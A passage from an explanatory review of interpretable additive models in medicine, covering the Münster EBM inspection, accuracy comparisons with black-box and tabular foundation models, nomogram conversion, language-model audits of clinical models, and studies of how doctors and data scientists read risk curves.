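Their clearest discovery concerned partial thromboplastin time, which measures how long blood takes to clot. One of its curves gave a lower risk to patients whose longest clotting time in the last three days was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. From histograms of the patients' values, the team learned that the hospital had changed its measurement procedure in 2019. The curve reflected the old procedure for heart surgery patients and would not apply to new patients, so the team removed all five clotting-time curves.

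They also removed all five two-feature surfaces because they could not work out what the combinations meant for patients. One surface combined a patient's age with how much the blood's acid balance had varied over three days. The team could read the surface, but doctors do not normally think about these two measurements together.

Many other decisions were less clear. Most functions had some problem, so the team removed only those with an obvious fault that affected many patients. They kept the age curve despite an unexplained peak at 60. They removed the curve for variation in acid balance over three days but kept the one for a single day. One curve assigned a higher risk to patients with a haematocrit of 25–28.5% than to patients with slightly lower values, which contradicts medical knowledge. The paper gives this curve as an example of one the team removed, but the paper's full list of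 functions marks it as kept.

The team noticed that they tended to invent explanations for curves without clear evidence. They were also more inclined to trust that the algorithm had found something useful when a curve was hard to interpret. Hegselmann and colleagues expect other inspectors would often make different choices, but they could not measure this with only one team.

The zero in the first row of the table is weak evidence that the model was fair. The automatic feature selection had already dropped the patient's sex, so the team had no curve to inspect for that feature. Hegselmann and colleagues acknowledge that the selection may have removed features that would have revealed other problems.

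### Did inspection improve the model?

Hegselmann and colleagues report that inspection improved performance on held-out data, and they take this as a sign that the model generalises better. Their figures for the earlier versions suggest another explanation. The values after ± are standard deviations over five versions trained on different periods.

| Version of the EBM | Precision-recall area | AUROC |
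|---|---|---|
| All 1,423 single-feature curves | 0.151 ± 0.028 | 0.652 ± 0.034 |
| 80 selected curves | 0.130 ± 0.021 | 0.681 ± 0.026 |
| 80 curves and five surfaces, before inspection | 0.113 ± 0.018 | 0.646 ± 0.010 |
| 67 curves, after inspection | 0.119 ± 0.020 | 0.680 ± 0.025 |

The inspected model shows a gain only over the model in the third row. Adding the five surfaces had lowered the AUROC from 0.681 to 0.646, and the team raised it to 0.680 by removing them along with 13 curves. The inspected model had almost the same AUROC as the version with 80 curves and no surfaces, and a slightly lower precision-recall area. That difference is small relative to the variation between training periods, so the results do not show whether removing the 13 curves helped or harmed accuracy.

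The five surfaces had also ranked as the most important functions in the model, based on the average size of each function's contribution rather than its effect on accuracy.

Inspecting a model can be worthwhile even when it doesn't raise accuracy. The clotting-time curves depended on a procedure that the hospital no longer used, and removing them simplified the model with little or no measurable loss of accuracy.

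### Testing an edited model

The original model's test results do not apply to an edited model, and repeating the same test is not enough to show whether the edit was correct. If an editor removes the asthma effect, the AUROC will probably fall slightly even if the edit was correct, because asthma patients in the test data also received intensive care. If the AUROC stays the same, the edit may still have been too small, because patients with asthma make up only part of the test data.

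A test on data from another hospital helps only if it uses the edited curves. Hegselmann and colleagues retrained their model on American intensive care records, using nearly all the same features. This showed that those features could predict readmission elsewhere, but it did not test the curves the team had inspected in Münster.

It is worth checking calibration separately among the patients affected by the edit, but for an admission tool even that check uses outcomes under existing care. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues proposed a more direct test, a trial that would randomly give some doctors access to the model and compare deaths, serious complications and the number of patients treated at home. Randomizing access to the model avoids randomly sending severely ill patients home, which would be unethical.

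### Audits with language models

Inspecting a large model by hand takes a long time. At the Münster team's pace, inspecting the 4,456 terms in Caruana and colleagues' hospital readmission model would take about 210 hours. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) also criticises EBMs as slow to inspect, because each curve has many bins to check.

Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) showed in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* that language models can describe an additive model's curves, point out surprising effects and suggest what might be wrong. It is harder to tell how often these suggestions are correct.

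In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang tested this in November 2026 on models with known flaws. They trained eight models, including two EBMs, on data from a large stroke trial and made three flawed copies of each. One copy underestimated risk for a subgroup, another reversed the effect of an established risk factor such as age, and the third had an implausible step in a curve. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could request predictions for any patient it described but could not see the model's curves or weights, and its instructions did not mention planted flaws.

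It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits (96%), typically in about 16 minutes. A conventional program found all 24 flaws, but Liu and Yang had written it knowing what kinds of flaw to look for.

The language model reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed. Most of these described something in the audited model that was too small to count, usually a step of around 0.15 log-odds in a model built from trees. The other failed reports, 15% of the total, described problems that were not in the model. A hospital using such an audit would therefore need to check every report against the model's predictions.

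Liu and Yang also asked the language model for unexpected relationships that might reveal something new about patients. It listed 601 in the eight unaltered models, and only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. When the researchers first discarded relationships that were not clearly present in the training data, 33% of the remaining ones held. After the same check, 30% of the relationships found by a simple statistical search held.

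These audits would probably flag a model in which asthma lowers the risk of death, since that resembles a reversed risk factor. But Liu and Yang added the flaws to finished models, whereas the asthma pattern was a real feature of the data. Querying the pneumonia model could not have shown that asthma patients received more intensive care. The researchers learned of that possibility by asking the project's doctors.

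## Accuracy compared with black-box models

Additive models have usually predicted about as well as boosted trees and ordinary neural networks on tables of clinical measurements. A newer kind of neural network is clearly ahead on general benchmarks, but it is uncertain how much of that advantage would carry over to patient records. Making an additive model small enough for doctors to review can reduce accuracy more than choosing an additive model in the first place.

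### The argument over a trade-off

The argument for a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is that a large neural network or tree ensemble can approximate any GAM as closely as desired and can also represent relationships that a GAM cannot. With unlimited data, the flexible model would never do worse, and it would do better whenever risk depended on combinations of features that the GAM leaves out. On this view, a hospital should use the most accurate black box and explain it afterwards. Selbæk and Hammer drew the same conclusion from their experiments.

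*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, takes the opposite position. They argue that interpretable models generally lose no accuracy, that most algorithms perform similarly on tabular data, and that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models wherever possible. They also argue that combining messy data with a complicated model leads to worse decisions, whereas someone who can see a strange curve in an interpretable model may trace it to a fault in the data. The pneumonia database, for example, stored missing heart rates as zero.

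When data are limited, a model that can represent interactions is not necessarily more accurate than an additive one. With ten yes-or-no features, an additive model needs 11 numbers, one for each feature and an intercept. An unrestricted model needs a separate risk for each of the 1,024 possible combinations, and 5,000 patients would provide an average of about five per combination. Which model is more accurate depends on whether, in the data at hand, omitting interactions causes larger errors than fitting chance variation in such small groups.

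*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by Hand, published more than 15 years earlier, in which simple models often achieved over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a widely used collection of datasets.

### Clinical comparisons

The table gives AUROCs from three clinical studies. The first two rows are from Caruana and colleagues, and the next two are from the intensive care study in Münster, whose team also retrained its model on American records. The last row is from *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues, 2026).

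| Outcome | Year | Additive model | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | 2015 | 0.858 (GA2M) | 0.846 (random forest) |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 2015 | 0.783 (GA2M) | 0.784 (LogitBoost, boosted trees) |
| Return to intensive care or death within three days, Münster | 2022 | 0.680 (EBM) | 0.665 (gradient boosting) |
| The same, American records | 2022 | 0.760 (EBM) | 0.772 (gradient boosting) |
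| Death within a year of a heart transplant | 2026 | 0.647 (EBM) | 0.646 (XGBoost) |

The additive model is ahead in three rows and behind in two, never by more than 0.015. Most of these gaps could be due to chance. About 470 of the 4,352 pneumonia test patients died, which gives each AUROC a standard error of about 0.01, although comparing two models on the same patients cancels some of that error. In Münster, the EBM's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.025 across training periods. The 2015 comparisons are also dated, because neither a random forest nor LogitBoost would be the strongest black-box competitor today.

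Requiring linear effects reduced accuracy more than requiring additivity did. Logistic regression scored 0.843 on the pneumonia data and 0.620 on the transplant data, where a spline GAM scored 0.645. Allowing nonlinear effects therefore added 0.025 on the transplant data, and switching from the GAM to XGBoost added another 0.001.

The transplant study is the most demanding of the three because it tested the models on a later period. Pigot and colleagues trained the models on 32,543 patients who received a heart between 2000 and 2016, tuned them on the next three years and tested them on 9,255 patients from 2020 to 2022. The rules for allocating hearts changed in 2018, and the share of patients in intensive care before the operation rose from 30% in the training data to 55% in the test data. The researchers also used boosted trees to choose the 22 features, which should have favoured XGBoost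 if it favoured any model.

However, none of the models predicted these deaths well. Pigot and colleagues suggest that the registry lacks important biological and surgical information. When so little of the outcome is predictable, a black-box model can't do much better than an interpretable one, so similar performance here is weaker evidence for interpretable models than similar performance at an AUROC of 0.85 would be.

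The choice of additive method mattered more than the choice between additive and black-box models. A neural additive model reached 0.615, well below the EBM and the spline GAM. The algorithms that Chang and colleagues found almost equally accurate did not include neural additive models. The carotid plaque study also reported a near tie, on only 50 patients, between its additive model and a black-box model.

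### Results across many datasets

Benchmarks that cover many datasets depend less on any single result. In *GAM(e) Changer or Not?*, Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022) compared five additive or nearly additive models with six common ones on 12 datasets, one of them about strokes. They mostly used default settings, which can understate the accuracy of methods that need tuning. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), largely the same team, tuned seven GAMs and seven common models on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on tabular data. This means that an accurate model does not have to be a black box, although a black box may still be more accurate on a particular dataset.

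Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025) reached a similar conclusion about neural networks in their systematic review, *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*. They collected 143 papers that had tried both GAMs and neural networks on the same data, 430 datasets in all, and found neither consistently better. For yes-or-no outcomes, they analysed the AUROCs from 111 datasets. GAMs had an advantage on small datasets (up to 350 records) before 2017, and networks had a slight advantage on large datasets (2,800 records or more) until about 2015. Neither difference was clear in later papers.

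In the review by Doohan and colleagues, AUROC results from the same paper had a correlation of 0.97. If a GAM beat a network on one of a paper's datasets, it tended to do so on the others by a similar margin. The type of data could explain this, as could the researchers' skill or effort in tuning one of the two models. The reviewers could not separate these explanations because most papers did not describe their tuning in enough detail. Most of the networks were also simple, so the review provides little evidence about boosted trees or more recent designs.

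*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, January 2026) is a still larger benchmark, covering 16 interpretable methods and 216 datasets. It compared the methods only with one another, so it does not address the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. EBMs were among the best methods for predicting a continuous outcome. On the 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, the researchers found no stable ranking, and properties such as the number of records or features did not reliably predict which method would perform best. A hospital choosing among interpretable models for a yes-or-no outcome would need to try several on its own data.

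### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models are the strongest challenge to the claim that algorithms perform alike on tabular data. These are pretrained neural networks such as TabPFN, which Jia and colleagues used to choose interaction terms. For each prediction, the network takes the data from both the training patients and the new patient as input.

In the first edition of the public leaderboard *TabArena* (2025), an EBM scored 1,292 and LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, scored 1,532. The scores are Elo ratings, which come from chess and depend on how often one method beats another. A 400-point lead corresponds to winning about 91% of the time (*Xiaomi-TabLDM*, 2026), so LightGBM's 240-point lead over the EBM corresponds to winning about 80% of the time.

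By the end of October 2026, the leaderboard had 99 entries. The table uses ratings from *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) for 38 datasets with categorical outcomes. The third column converts each rating into an expected share of wins against the EBM. The last column shows how much lower the error of the best method on each dataset was than that of the method in the row, as an average percentage. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUROC.

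| Model | Elo | Expected wins against the EBM | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 1,027 | 20% | 33% |
| Random forest | 1,151 | 34% | 26% |
| EBM | 1,268 | – | 23% |
| XGBoost | 1,340 | 60% | 20% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,391 | 67% | 19% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,845 | 97% | 9% |
| LimiX-2 | 1,929 | 98% | 4% |

Every model above TabPFN-3.5 in the table is a single tuned model. Averaging several EBMs raises the rating to 1,302, but the combined model is harder to read as one set of curves.

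Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins but not by how much, so they can make a small but consistent advantage look enormous. The last column is a better guide to the size of the differences. If an EBM had an AUROC of 0.85, the average gaps would correspond to roughly 0.854 for XGBoost and 0.872 for TabPFN-3.5. The EBM's gap to boosted trees is small on this scale, but its gap to the foundation models is larger than any in the clinical table.

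EBMs do worse when the outcome is a quantity. On the leaderboard's 13 regression datasets, a tuned XGBoost model would be expected to beat a tuned EBM about 86% of the time. An additive model may therefore lose more accuracy in predicting how many days a patient will stay in hospital than in predicting whether the patient will survive.

These are general datasets, and hospital records differ from them in ways that could shrink the lead. A clinical model has to work on later patients and sometimes in other hospitals. Cheng and colleagues also report ratings from BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes tests on later periods and on new groups. The foundation model TabICLv2 led CatBoost by 170 points on TabArena's classification datasets but by only 7 on BeyondArena's. BeyondArena also contains much larger tables and more text, so the passage of time is only one possible reason for the smaller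 lead. A comparison with EBMs on hospital data, split by date as in the transplant study, would be much more informative for doctors.

Some researchers are trying to make foundation models interpretable. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, describe GAMformer, which produces all the risk curves of a GAM in a single pass. Their own method replaces the last layer of a foundation model with a kernel, so each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of training patients. It performed as well as existing foundation models on 55 datasets. A doctor could see which past patients had the most weight in a prediction, but not what each measurement contributed. The network that computes similarity between patients also remains a black box.

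### Where additivity should lose

According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), GAMs lose accuracy relative to black-box models on datasets dominated by interactions among many features. As an extreme example, suppose three features each take the value +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and patients have the disease exactly when the product of the three is +1. Knowing any one or two of the features leaves the probability of disease at one half. A GA2M would therefore do no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5), while a decision tree that split on all three features could classify every patient correctly.

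The effect of a clinical measurement rarely reverses from one group of patients to another. A high urea level may be worse in old patients than in young ones, but it is usually bad in both, so a single curve for urea captures much of its effect. In the transplant data, Pigot and colleagues gradually allowed more two-feature terms into a model derived from a neural network. Beyond a certain point, the extra terms improved the AUROC on the training patients but not on the patients used for tuning.

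In raw images, text and time series, a single input has almost no meaning by itself. The brightness of one pixel in an ultrasound image depends on where the probe was, and moving the image slightly changes every pixel even though the plaque it shows stays the same. In a doctor's note, the words "chest pain" mean the opposite after "no". A heart rate of 110 may be reassuring if it was 150 an hour ago and worrying if it was 70. A sum of separate curves for pixels, words or individual readings cannot represent these relationships.

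An additive model can still use such data if another program first turns them into meaningful features. The carotid study used measures of plaque texture, and the Münster study used summaries such as a patient's longest clotting time in three days. The additive model cannot use information that these features leave out, whereas a neural network trained on the raw data might. If a neural network computes the features, readers may not be able to tell what they mean, even though the curves are still readable.

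### Turning a black box into a nomogram

A team that already has an accurate black-box model can try to turn it into an additive score. The usual method is distillation, which trains a simple model to reproduce the black box's predictions instead of the patients' outcomes. Predictions are easier to learn from because a probability of 30% carries more information than the fact that one patient survived, but the simple model also learns the black box's mistakes.

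Pigot and colleagues used a related method called PRiSM, which takes the shapes of the curves from the black box and their importance from the outcomes. It works like this:

1. Compute a partial dependence plot on the log-odds scale for each feature j, and subtract the average prediction. Call the result φⱼ.
2. Compute a joint plot for each pair of features, and subtract the average prediction and the two single-feature curves. Call the result φⱼₖ. The 22 features give 22 curves and 231 surfaces.
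3. Look up every patient's values on these curves and surfaces, and use them as the features in a logistic regression that predicts the actual deaths. A penalty on the size of the weights removes the terms that help least.

The final score is

β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼ φⱼ(xⱼ) + Σⱼₖ βⱼₖ φⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

A weight of 1 keeps a curve at the height it had in the black box. If a curve adds 0.8 to the log-odds of patients with poor kidney function and its weight is 0.5, it adds 0.4 to their final score. Weighting the curves could correct the wrong heights that Selbæk and Hammer noticed in partial dependence plots. But the plots still average over unrealistic combinations of features, and Pigot and colleagues acknowledge that rare combinations could influence which terms the method keeps.

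They drew each score as a nomogram, a chart that gives points for each measurement and converts the total into a risk. Many recent clinical papers also present a "machine-learning nomogram". Pigot and colleagues point out that these typically use the black box only to choose features and then fit an ordinary logistic regression, which discards the curves.

The researchers converted five models into nomograms. Four were trained on the transplant data, and the fifth was IMPACT, a published clinical score for transplant patients. They had decided in advance that each nomogram must keep at least 90% of the amount by which its source model's AUROC exceeded 0.5. For XGBoost, with an AUROC of 0.646, that meant at least 0.631. All five nomograms met this threshold, even allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, and the largest drop in AUROC was 0.003. The IMPACT nomogram had a higher AUROC than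 IMPACT itself (0.630 against 0.619), probably because the regression adjusted the old score's weights to newer data.

Every model ranked Black recipients less accurately than White recipients, with an AUROC 0.03 to 0.07 lower, and converting the models to nomograms did not noticeably change this. The additive models trained from scratch had the same problem, so Pigot and colleagues suspect that the available features and the patient group are the cause, not the type of model.

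Training a neural network and converting it to a nomogram also brought almost no gain in accuracy. The spline GAM, trained directly on the outcomes, had an AUROC of 0.645 with 22 curves and no interaction terms. The neural network's nomogram had an AUROC of 0.646 with 20 curves and ten interaction surfaces. A team without an existing model could have fitted the GAM instead. Conversion makes more sense for a model that a hospital already uses, or for a published score whose original data are no longer available.

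### The price of a shorter model

Comparisons between additive and black-box models usually don't limit the number of terms in the additive model. This favours the case for interpretable models, since few people would read thousands of curves. One GA2M for predicting deaths in intensive care had an AUROC of 0.872 with 714 features and 0.850 with the 34 that people could review. That loss of 0.022 is larger than any difference between an additive model and a black box in the clinical table. At the Münster team's pace, inspecting all 714 curves would take about 34 hours, compared with less than two hours for 34 curves.

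Pigot and colleagues also made shorter versions of their nomograms. For the versions in the last column, they kept the selected terms but refitted the curves to the patients' outcomes.

| Source model | Source AUROC | Full nomogram | Short nomogram | Short nomogram with new curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.645 | 0.646 (30 terms) | 0.636 (10 terms) | 0.641 |
| XGBoost | 0.646 | 0.644 (26 terms) | 0.635 (11 terms) | 0.646 |
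| Random forest | 0.642 | 0.641 (22 terms) | 0.621 (8 terms) | 0.624 |
| Logistic regression | 0.620 | 0.625 (21 terms) | 0.611 (9 terms) | 0.625 |
| IMPACT | 0.619 | 0.630 (9 terms) | 0.601 (5 terms) | 0.620 |

Removing features from the models lowered performance by 0.009 to 0.029, and refitting the curves recovered some or all of that loss. This is probably because each curve in a large model describes a feature's effect when all the other features are also included. Once most of those are removed, the remaining curves have to change shape to account for part of the missing effects. Anyone who shortens an additive model should therefore refit it and inspect the new curves.

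The XGBoost nomogram with 11 refitted curves was as accurate as the full XGBoost model, so using fewer curves does not always reduce accuracy. In Münster, cutting 1,423 curves to 80 raised the AUROC but lowered the area under the precision-recall curve. Because few patients had the outcome, many of the extra curves may have fitted noise.

### What a small gap means for decisions

An AUROC advantage of 0.01 means that, out of 100 pairs each with one patient who died and one who survived, the better model ranks one more pair correctly. Doctors typically act when an individual patient's risk exceeds some threshold, so the accuracy of the probabilities near that threshold matters more than how well the model ranks pairs.

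Transplant models with almost the same AUROC overestimated deaths by different amounts, an error the AUROC does not measure. The AUROCs of XGBoost and the neural network differed by 0.001, but XGBoost predicted about 14% more deaths than occurred, and the neural network 24% more. The random forest and its nomogram also had almost the same AUROC, but the random forest predicted 23% too many deaths and the nomogram only 9%. If the neural network's excess were the same at every level of risk, a patient with a predicted risk of 10% would have an actual risk of about 8%. Hospitals have to check for this kind of error, but can often correct it by adjusting the intercept.

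Net benefit measures the value of acting on a model at a chosen threshold t:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients, true positives are flagged patients who have the outcome, and false positives are those who do not. A threshold of 10% makes the last factor 1/9, so finding one patient who would have died is worth nine false alarms. Suppose two models each flag 300 of 1,000 patients, and 50 of the patients flagged by the first model die, compared with 51 of those flagged by the second. The net benefits are 0.0222 and 0.0233, a difference equivalent to correctly predicting about one more death per 1,000 patients with no additional false alarms.

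Pigot and colleagues found similar net benefit for the black boxes and their nomograms, including the short ones with new curves, at thresholds between 5% and 20%. They did not test the differences formally. Net benefit is calculated as if doctors act on every prediction above the threshold, so these results do not establish that either kind of model would improve care.

Whether a difference of one patient in 1,000 is negligible depends on how many patients the model will assess. At a transplant centre that does 50 operations a year, it would affect about one patient every 20 years. A national screening programme that assessed a million people might reasonably accept a less readable model for the extra accuracy, because the difference would affect about 1,000 of them.

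## Whether clinicians read risk curves correctly

To review a risk curve, a doctor has to read its height at a given value, understand its overall shape and judge whether the pattern belongs in the model. In a small test from 2020, doctors read values well and described shapes fairly well, but they agreed no better than chance on which curves to keep. Other studies found that even people who work with machine learning often misunderstand what the height of a curve means.

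### Twelve doctors and eight functions

*An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020) tested twelve doctors from the intensive care and anaesthesiology department in Münster. Four had a scientific background, four were specialists and four were residents. After a ten-minute training video, the doctors filled in a questionnaire about eight functions from a GA2M that predicts death in intensive care. Four were single-feature curves and four were heat maps. The researchers chose four functions that followed medical knowledge and four that contradicted it.

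| Group | Values read correctly | Statements about shape judged correctly | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific background | 89% | 82% | Certain |
| Specialists | 100% | 89% | Certain to Slightly Uncertain |
| Residents | 84% | 78% | Slightly Uncertain |
| All twelve | 91% | 83% | Certain |

For the first column, the doctors read the height of each function at a given value and found a value that produced a given height. Most mistakes came from rounding or from reading the neighbouring bin. Hegselmann and colleagues consider this task very weak evidence of understanding, and they asked only about bins wide enough to see on the screen.

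The second column covers 30 yes-or-no statements, for example that a respiratory rate of 35 carries a lower risk than a rate of 30. The average doctor got five wrong, a score of 83%. Since guessing would get half right, someone who knew about two-thirds of the answers and guessed the rest would be expected to score the same. The paper's margin of ±2 percentage points matches a calculation that treats all 360 answers as independent, but they came from only twelve people, so the real uncertainty is larger.

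The doctors rated their confidence on a seven-level scale, where "certain" was the second-highest level. Confidence did not closely follow accuracy. Doctors with a scientific background were the most confident, but the specialists gave more correct answers. Hegselmann and colleagues warn that doctors may overestimate how well they understand the functions.

### Agreement on which functions to keep

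The questionnaire also asked whether each function should be part of the model. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Observed disagreement is how often two doctors gave different answers about the same function. Expected disagreement is how often two answers drawn at random from all the answers would differ. Complete agreement gives an alpha of 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. For example, if half of all answers are "keep", two random answers differ about 50% of the time. If two doctors judging the same function differ 49.5% of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.495/0.5 = 0.01.

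The doctors' alpha was 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.10. Knowing which function a doctor was looking at would have barely helped predict their answer, even though half the functions contradicted medical knowledge. Alpha was highest among the doctors with a scientific background (0.21), but this group had only four people and the interval ran from −0.21 to 0.52.

Hegselmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in strictness. Some doctors kept many functions and would have treated the model's output with caution, while others kept only functions that matched their medical knowledge. Strictness probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement. If the doctors had differed only in strictness, they would have ranked the functions in the same order and still agreed about the best and worst ones. Alpha would then have been clearly above zero, unless most doctors kept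 nearly everything or nearly nothing.

The task may also have made agreement harder. The questionnaire did not define what would justify removing a function, whereas the later inspection team agreed on four kinds of problem in advance. The researchers also left out histograms and error bars to keep the plots simple, so the doctors could not tell whether an odd stretch of a curve was based on few patients or many.

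In other ways the test was easier than a real review, because the researchers picked the eight functions from 68 and excluded features that made little medical sense, such as the standard deviation of a patient's height. The participants were volunteers from one department, and German speakers answered an English questionnaire that the researchers had written themselves. The study did not compare the GA2M with another type of model or check whether the doctors' choices would have improved it.

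### Jagged curves and faint heat maps

The doctors could also write down what made each function hard to interpret. The most common complaints were:

- The heat maps showed only a weak signal without sharp borders (seven comments).
- The risk fluctuated with small changes in a measurement (seven comments).
- Some bins were too narrow to tell apart or to find with the mouse (five comments).
- The risk behaved strangely at very high or very low values (five comments).

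The researchers kept the software's default of 256 bins per feature, so some bins are too narrow to draw where many patients have similar values.

In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) measured how much more effort a curve takes to read when it is jagged. They recruited 83 people online and excluded 26 who did not answer all five questions correctly on a basic line-graph reading test. The other 57 rated the mental effort of reading GAM curves on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers used 144 curves from three types of GAM and removed all labels that would identify the features.

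The best predictor of effort was the number of kinks, meaning points where the curve changes from rising to falling or the reverse:

effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks)

The formula gives a predicted effort of 3.9 for a curve with four kinks, 4.4 for one with six and 7.1 for one with 50. It accounts for 86.4% of the variation in the curves' average ratings, although individual ratings would vary more. In a preliminary analysis, more participants made errors when reading curves with higher predicted effort. A sharp jump does not count as a kink if the curve keeps rising, so by this measure a curve can have clear thresholds and still be easy to read.

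The evidence on heat maps is mixed. The doctors in Münster judged statements about heat maps roughly as accurately as statements about curves. But when Kleinau and colleagues tested their subgroup tool on people with a lot of machine-learning experience, all of them struggled with its display of interactions, and only three eventually felt they understood it. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* reports that its 25 test participants also did poorly with a GA2M's plots.

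The tasks may explain part of the difference. The doctors looked at one heat map at a time, while the 25 participants had to combine a curve and several heat maps to work out how a prediction would change. Predicting a real patient's risk from a GA2M also requires combining plots.

### What a height of 0.15 means

The Münster questionnaire labelled the vertical axis "log10-odds", but the paper converts the model's baseline of −2.48 to a probability of 7.71%, which is correct only for natural logarithms. A reader who trusted the label would calculate a baseline risk of 0.33% and think that a height of 0.15 multiplies the odds by 1.41 instead of 1.16. Every contribution would seem 2.3 times as large as it is on the log-odds scale.

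This mistake would not affect the shape of a curve, the sign of a contribution or the order of patients by risk, so the doctors could answer the questions correctly without knowing what the numbers meant. In the questionnaire, the doctors were even asked for the "risk of in-hospital mortality" at a respiratory rate of 37.93, although the curve gives only that measurement's contribution to the score. One doctor said log10-odds were difficult to interpret, and another was confused that low risk was negative.

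*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could predict the effect of a change on the log-odds scale. In its example, adding 1.61 to the log-odds raises Alice's risk from 10% to 36% and Bob's from 25% to 63%, so only Bob crosses a threshold of 50%. This is hard to see from the number 1.61 without doing the calculation.

The participants were 36 AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan Chase. In each of six scenarios, they saw the coefficients of two models, each with two features, along with an example input and both models' predictions for it. One model was a logistic regression and the other a linearised version of it, but the participants did not know this. They then had to say whether each prediction would rise or fall when one feature changed, and by roughly how much (0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3).

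Most people could tell the direction of the change with both models, but more could with the linearised model, by 3 to 16 percentage points (95% interval). For the size of the change, the linearised model's advantage was 23 to 50 points. With the logistic model, the most common answer was "don't know", followed by wrong answers. Thirteen people chose the linearised model as easier to use and one chose the logistic model, but a larger number chose neither.

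Dervovic and colleagues conclude that logistic models provide limited and misleading explanations. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because nobody told the participants that one set of coefficients was in log-odds. They had to guess the rule from three training scenarios. A natural first guess is to multiply the coefficient by the change in the feature, which is right for the linearised model. A doctor with a labelled curve and a conversion table might do better. The study also used straight-line effects rather than curves and did not include clinicians.

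### Replacing log-odds with percentage points

The linearised additive model proposed by Dervovic and colleagues keeps all the curves of a trained GAM without interaction terms but changes the final conversion. If s is the total log-odds, the predicted risk is

p = ½ + s/5.2, cut off at 0 and 1

With 5.2, this is the closest three-piece linear approximation to the usual conversion, measured by squared error. Dividing a contribution by 5.2 gives the change in risk, so a contribution of 0.5 adds almost 10 percentage points for every patient who stays between the cut-offs.

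| Total log-odds | Usual risk | Linearised risk |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 0% |
| −3 | 4.7% | 0% |
| −2 | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| −1 | 26.9% | 30.8% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

On public datasets about credit and bankruptcy, linearising three kinds of model lowered the AUROC by 0.003 or less and made calibration slightly worse. However, linearising also changes all risks below about 7% to 0 and all risks above 93% to 1. On data from one lending company, about 80% of the predictions of two of the models became 0 or 1.

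This makes the method a poor fit for many clinical outcomes, because they are often rare. In the Münster readmission data, the outcome followed 5.7% of intensive care stays, so a patient with that risk would get a prediction of 0%. Dervovic and colleagues suggest using a number larger than 5.2 when such differences matter, but this makes the approximation less accurate elsewhere.

### Data scientists who trusted the plots

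*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied data scientists, who might be expected to read model plots more critically than doctors. The 11 participants explored a model that predicts high incomes, six using a GAM and five using SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model. The researchers had planted several faults in the data. For instance, they set the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as software does when it fills in missing values with the mean. This created a spike in predicted income at age 38.

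Only four of the 11 questioned the spike. One GAM user wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and concluded that it made sense. The participants' average confidence in their understanding of the plots was 5.6 out of 7.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Those who saw GAM plots answered factual questions more accurately and with less effort than those who saw SHAP plots. But when the researchers asked what the vertical axis of a single-feature plot represented, 1.9% of participants across both tools gave an accurate description and 7.5% a partly accurate one. Another 43% repeated the axis title, perhaps because they were in a hurry, and the remaining 47.6% were wrong. Many thought the axis showed the model's prediction. Someone who made this mistake with a clinical GAM would read a height of 0.5 as a 50% risk, when it multiplies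 the odds by 1.65.

About half the participants saw manipulated summaries that showed the least important features as the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others did, but rated it just as ready for use.

A later experiment suggests that plots can make people less accurate. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) gave 119 practitioners the same questions about a dataset and a model. Those with static GAM or SHAP plots spent a fifth as long on the task as a group with no interpretability tools, and were 17% less accurate. The paper attributes this to people accepting the first plausible answer. Interactive tools did not solve the problem and took more mental effort. Some questions were about the data rather than the model, and the group without plots may have answered those by examining the data directly.

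### Questions a curve cannot answer

Even someone who reads a curve correctly may draw conclusions from it that it doesn't support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) showed nine people without machine-learning training a set of ICE curves for one applicant, taken from a neural network that scores applications for a higher credit limit. All nine treated the shape or size of a curve as a measure of the feature's importance and assumed that the same trends applied to other applicants.

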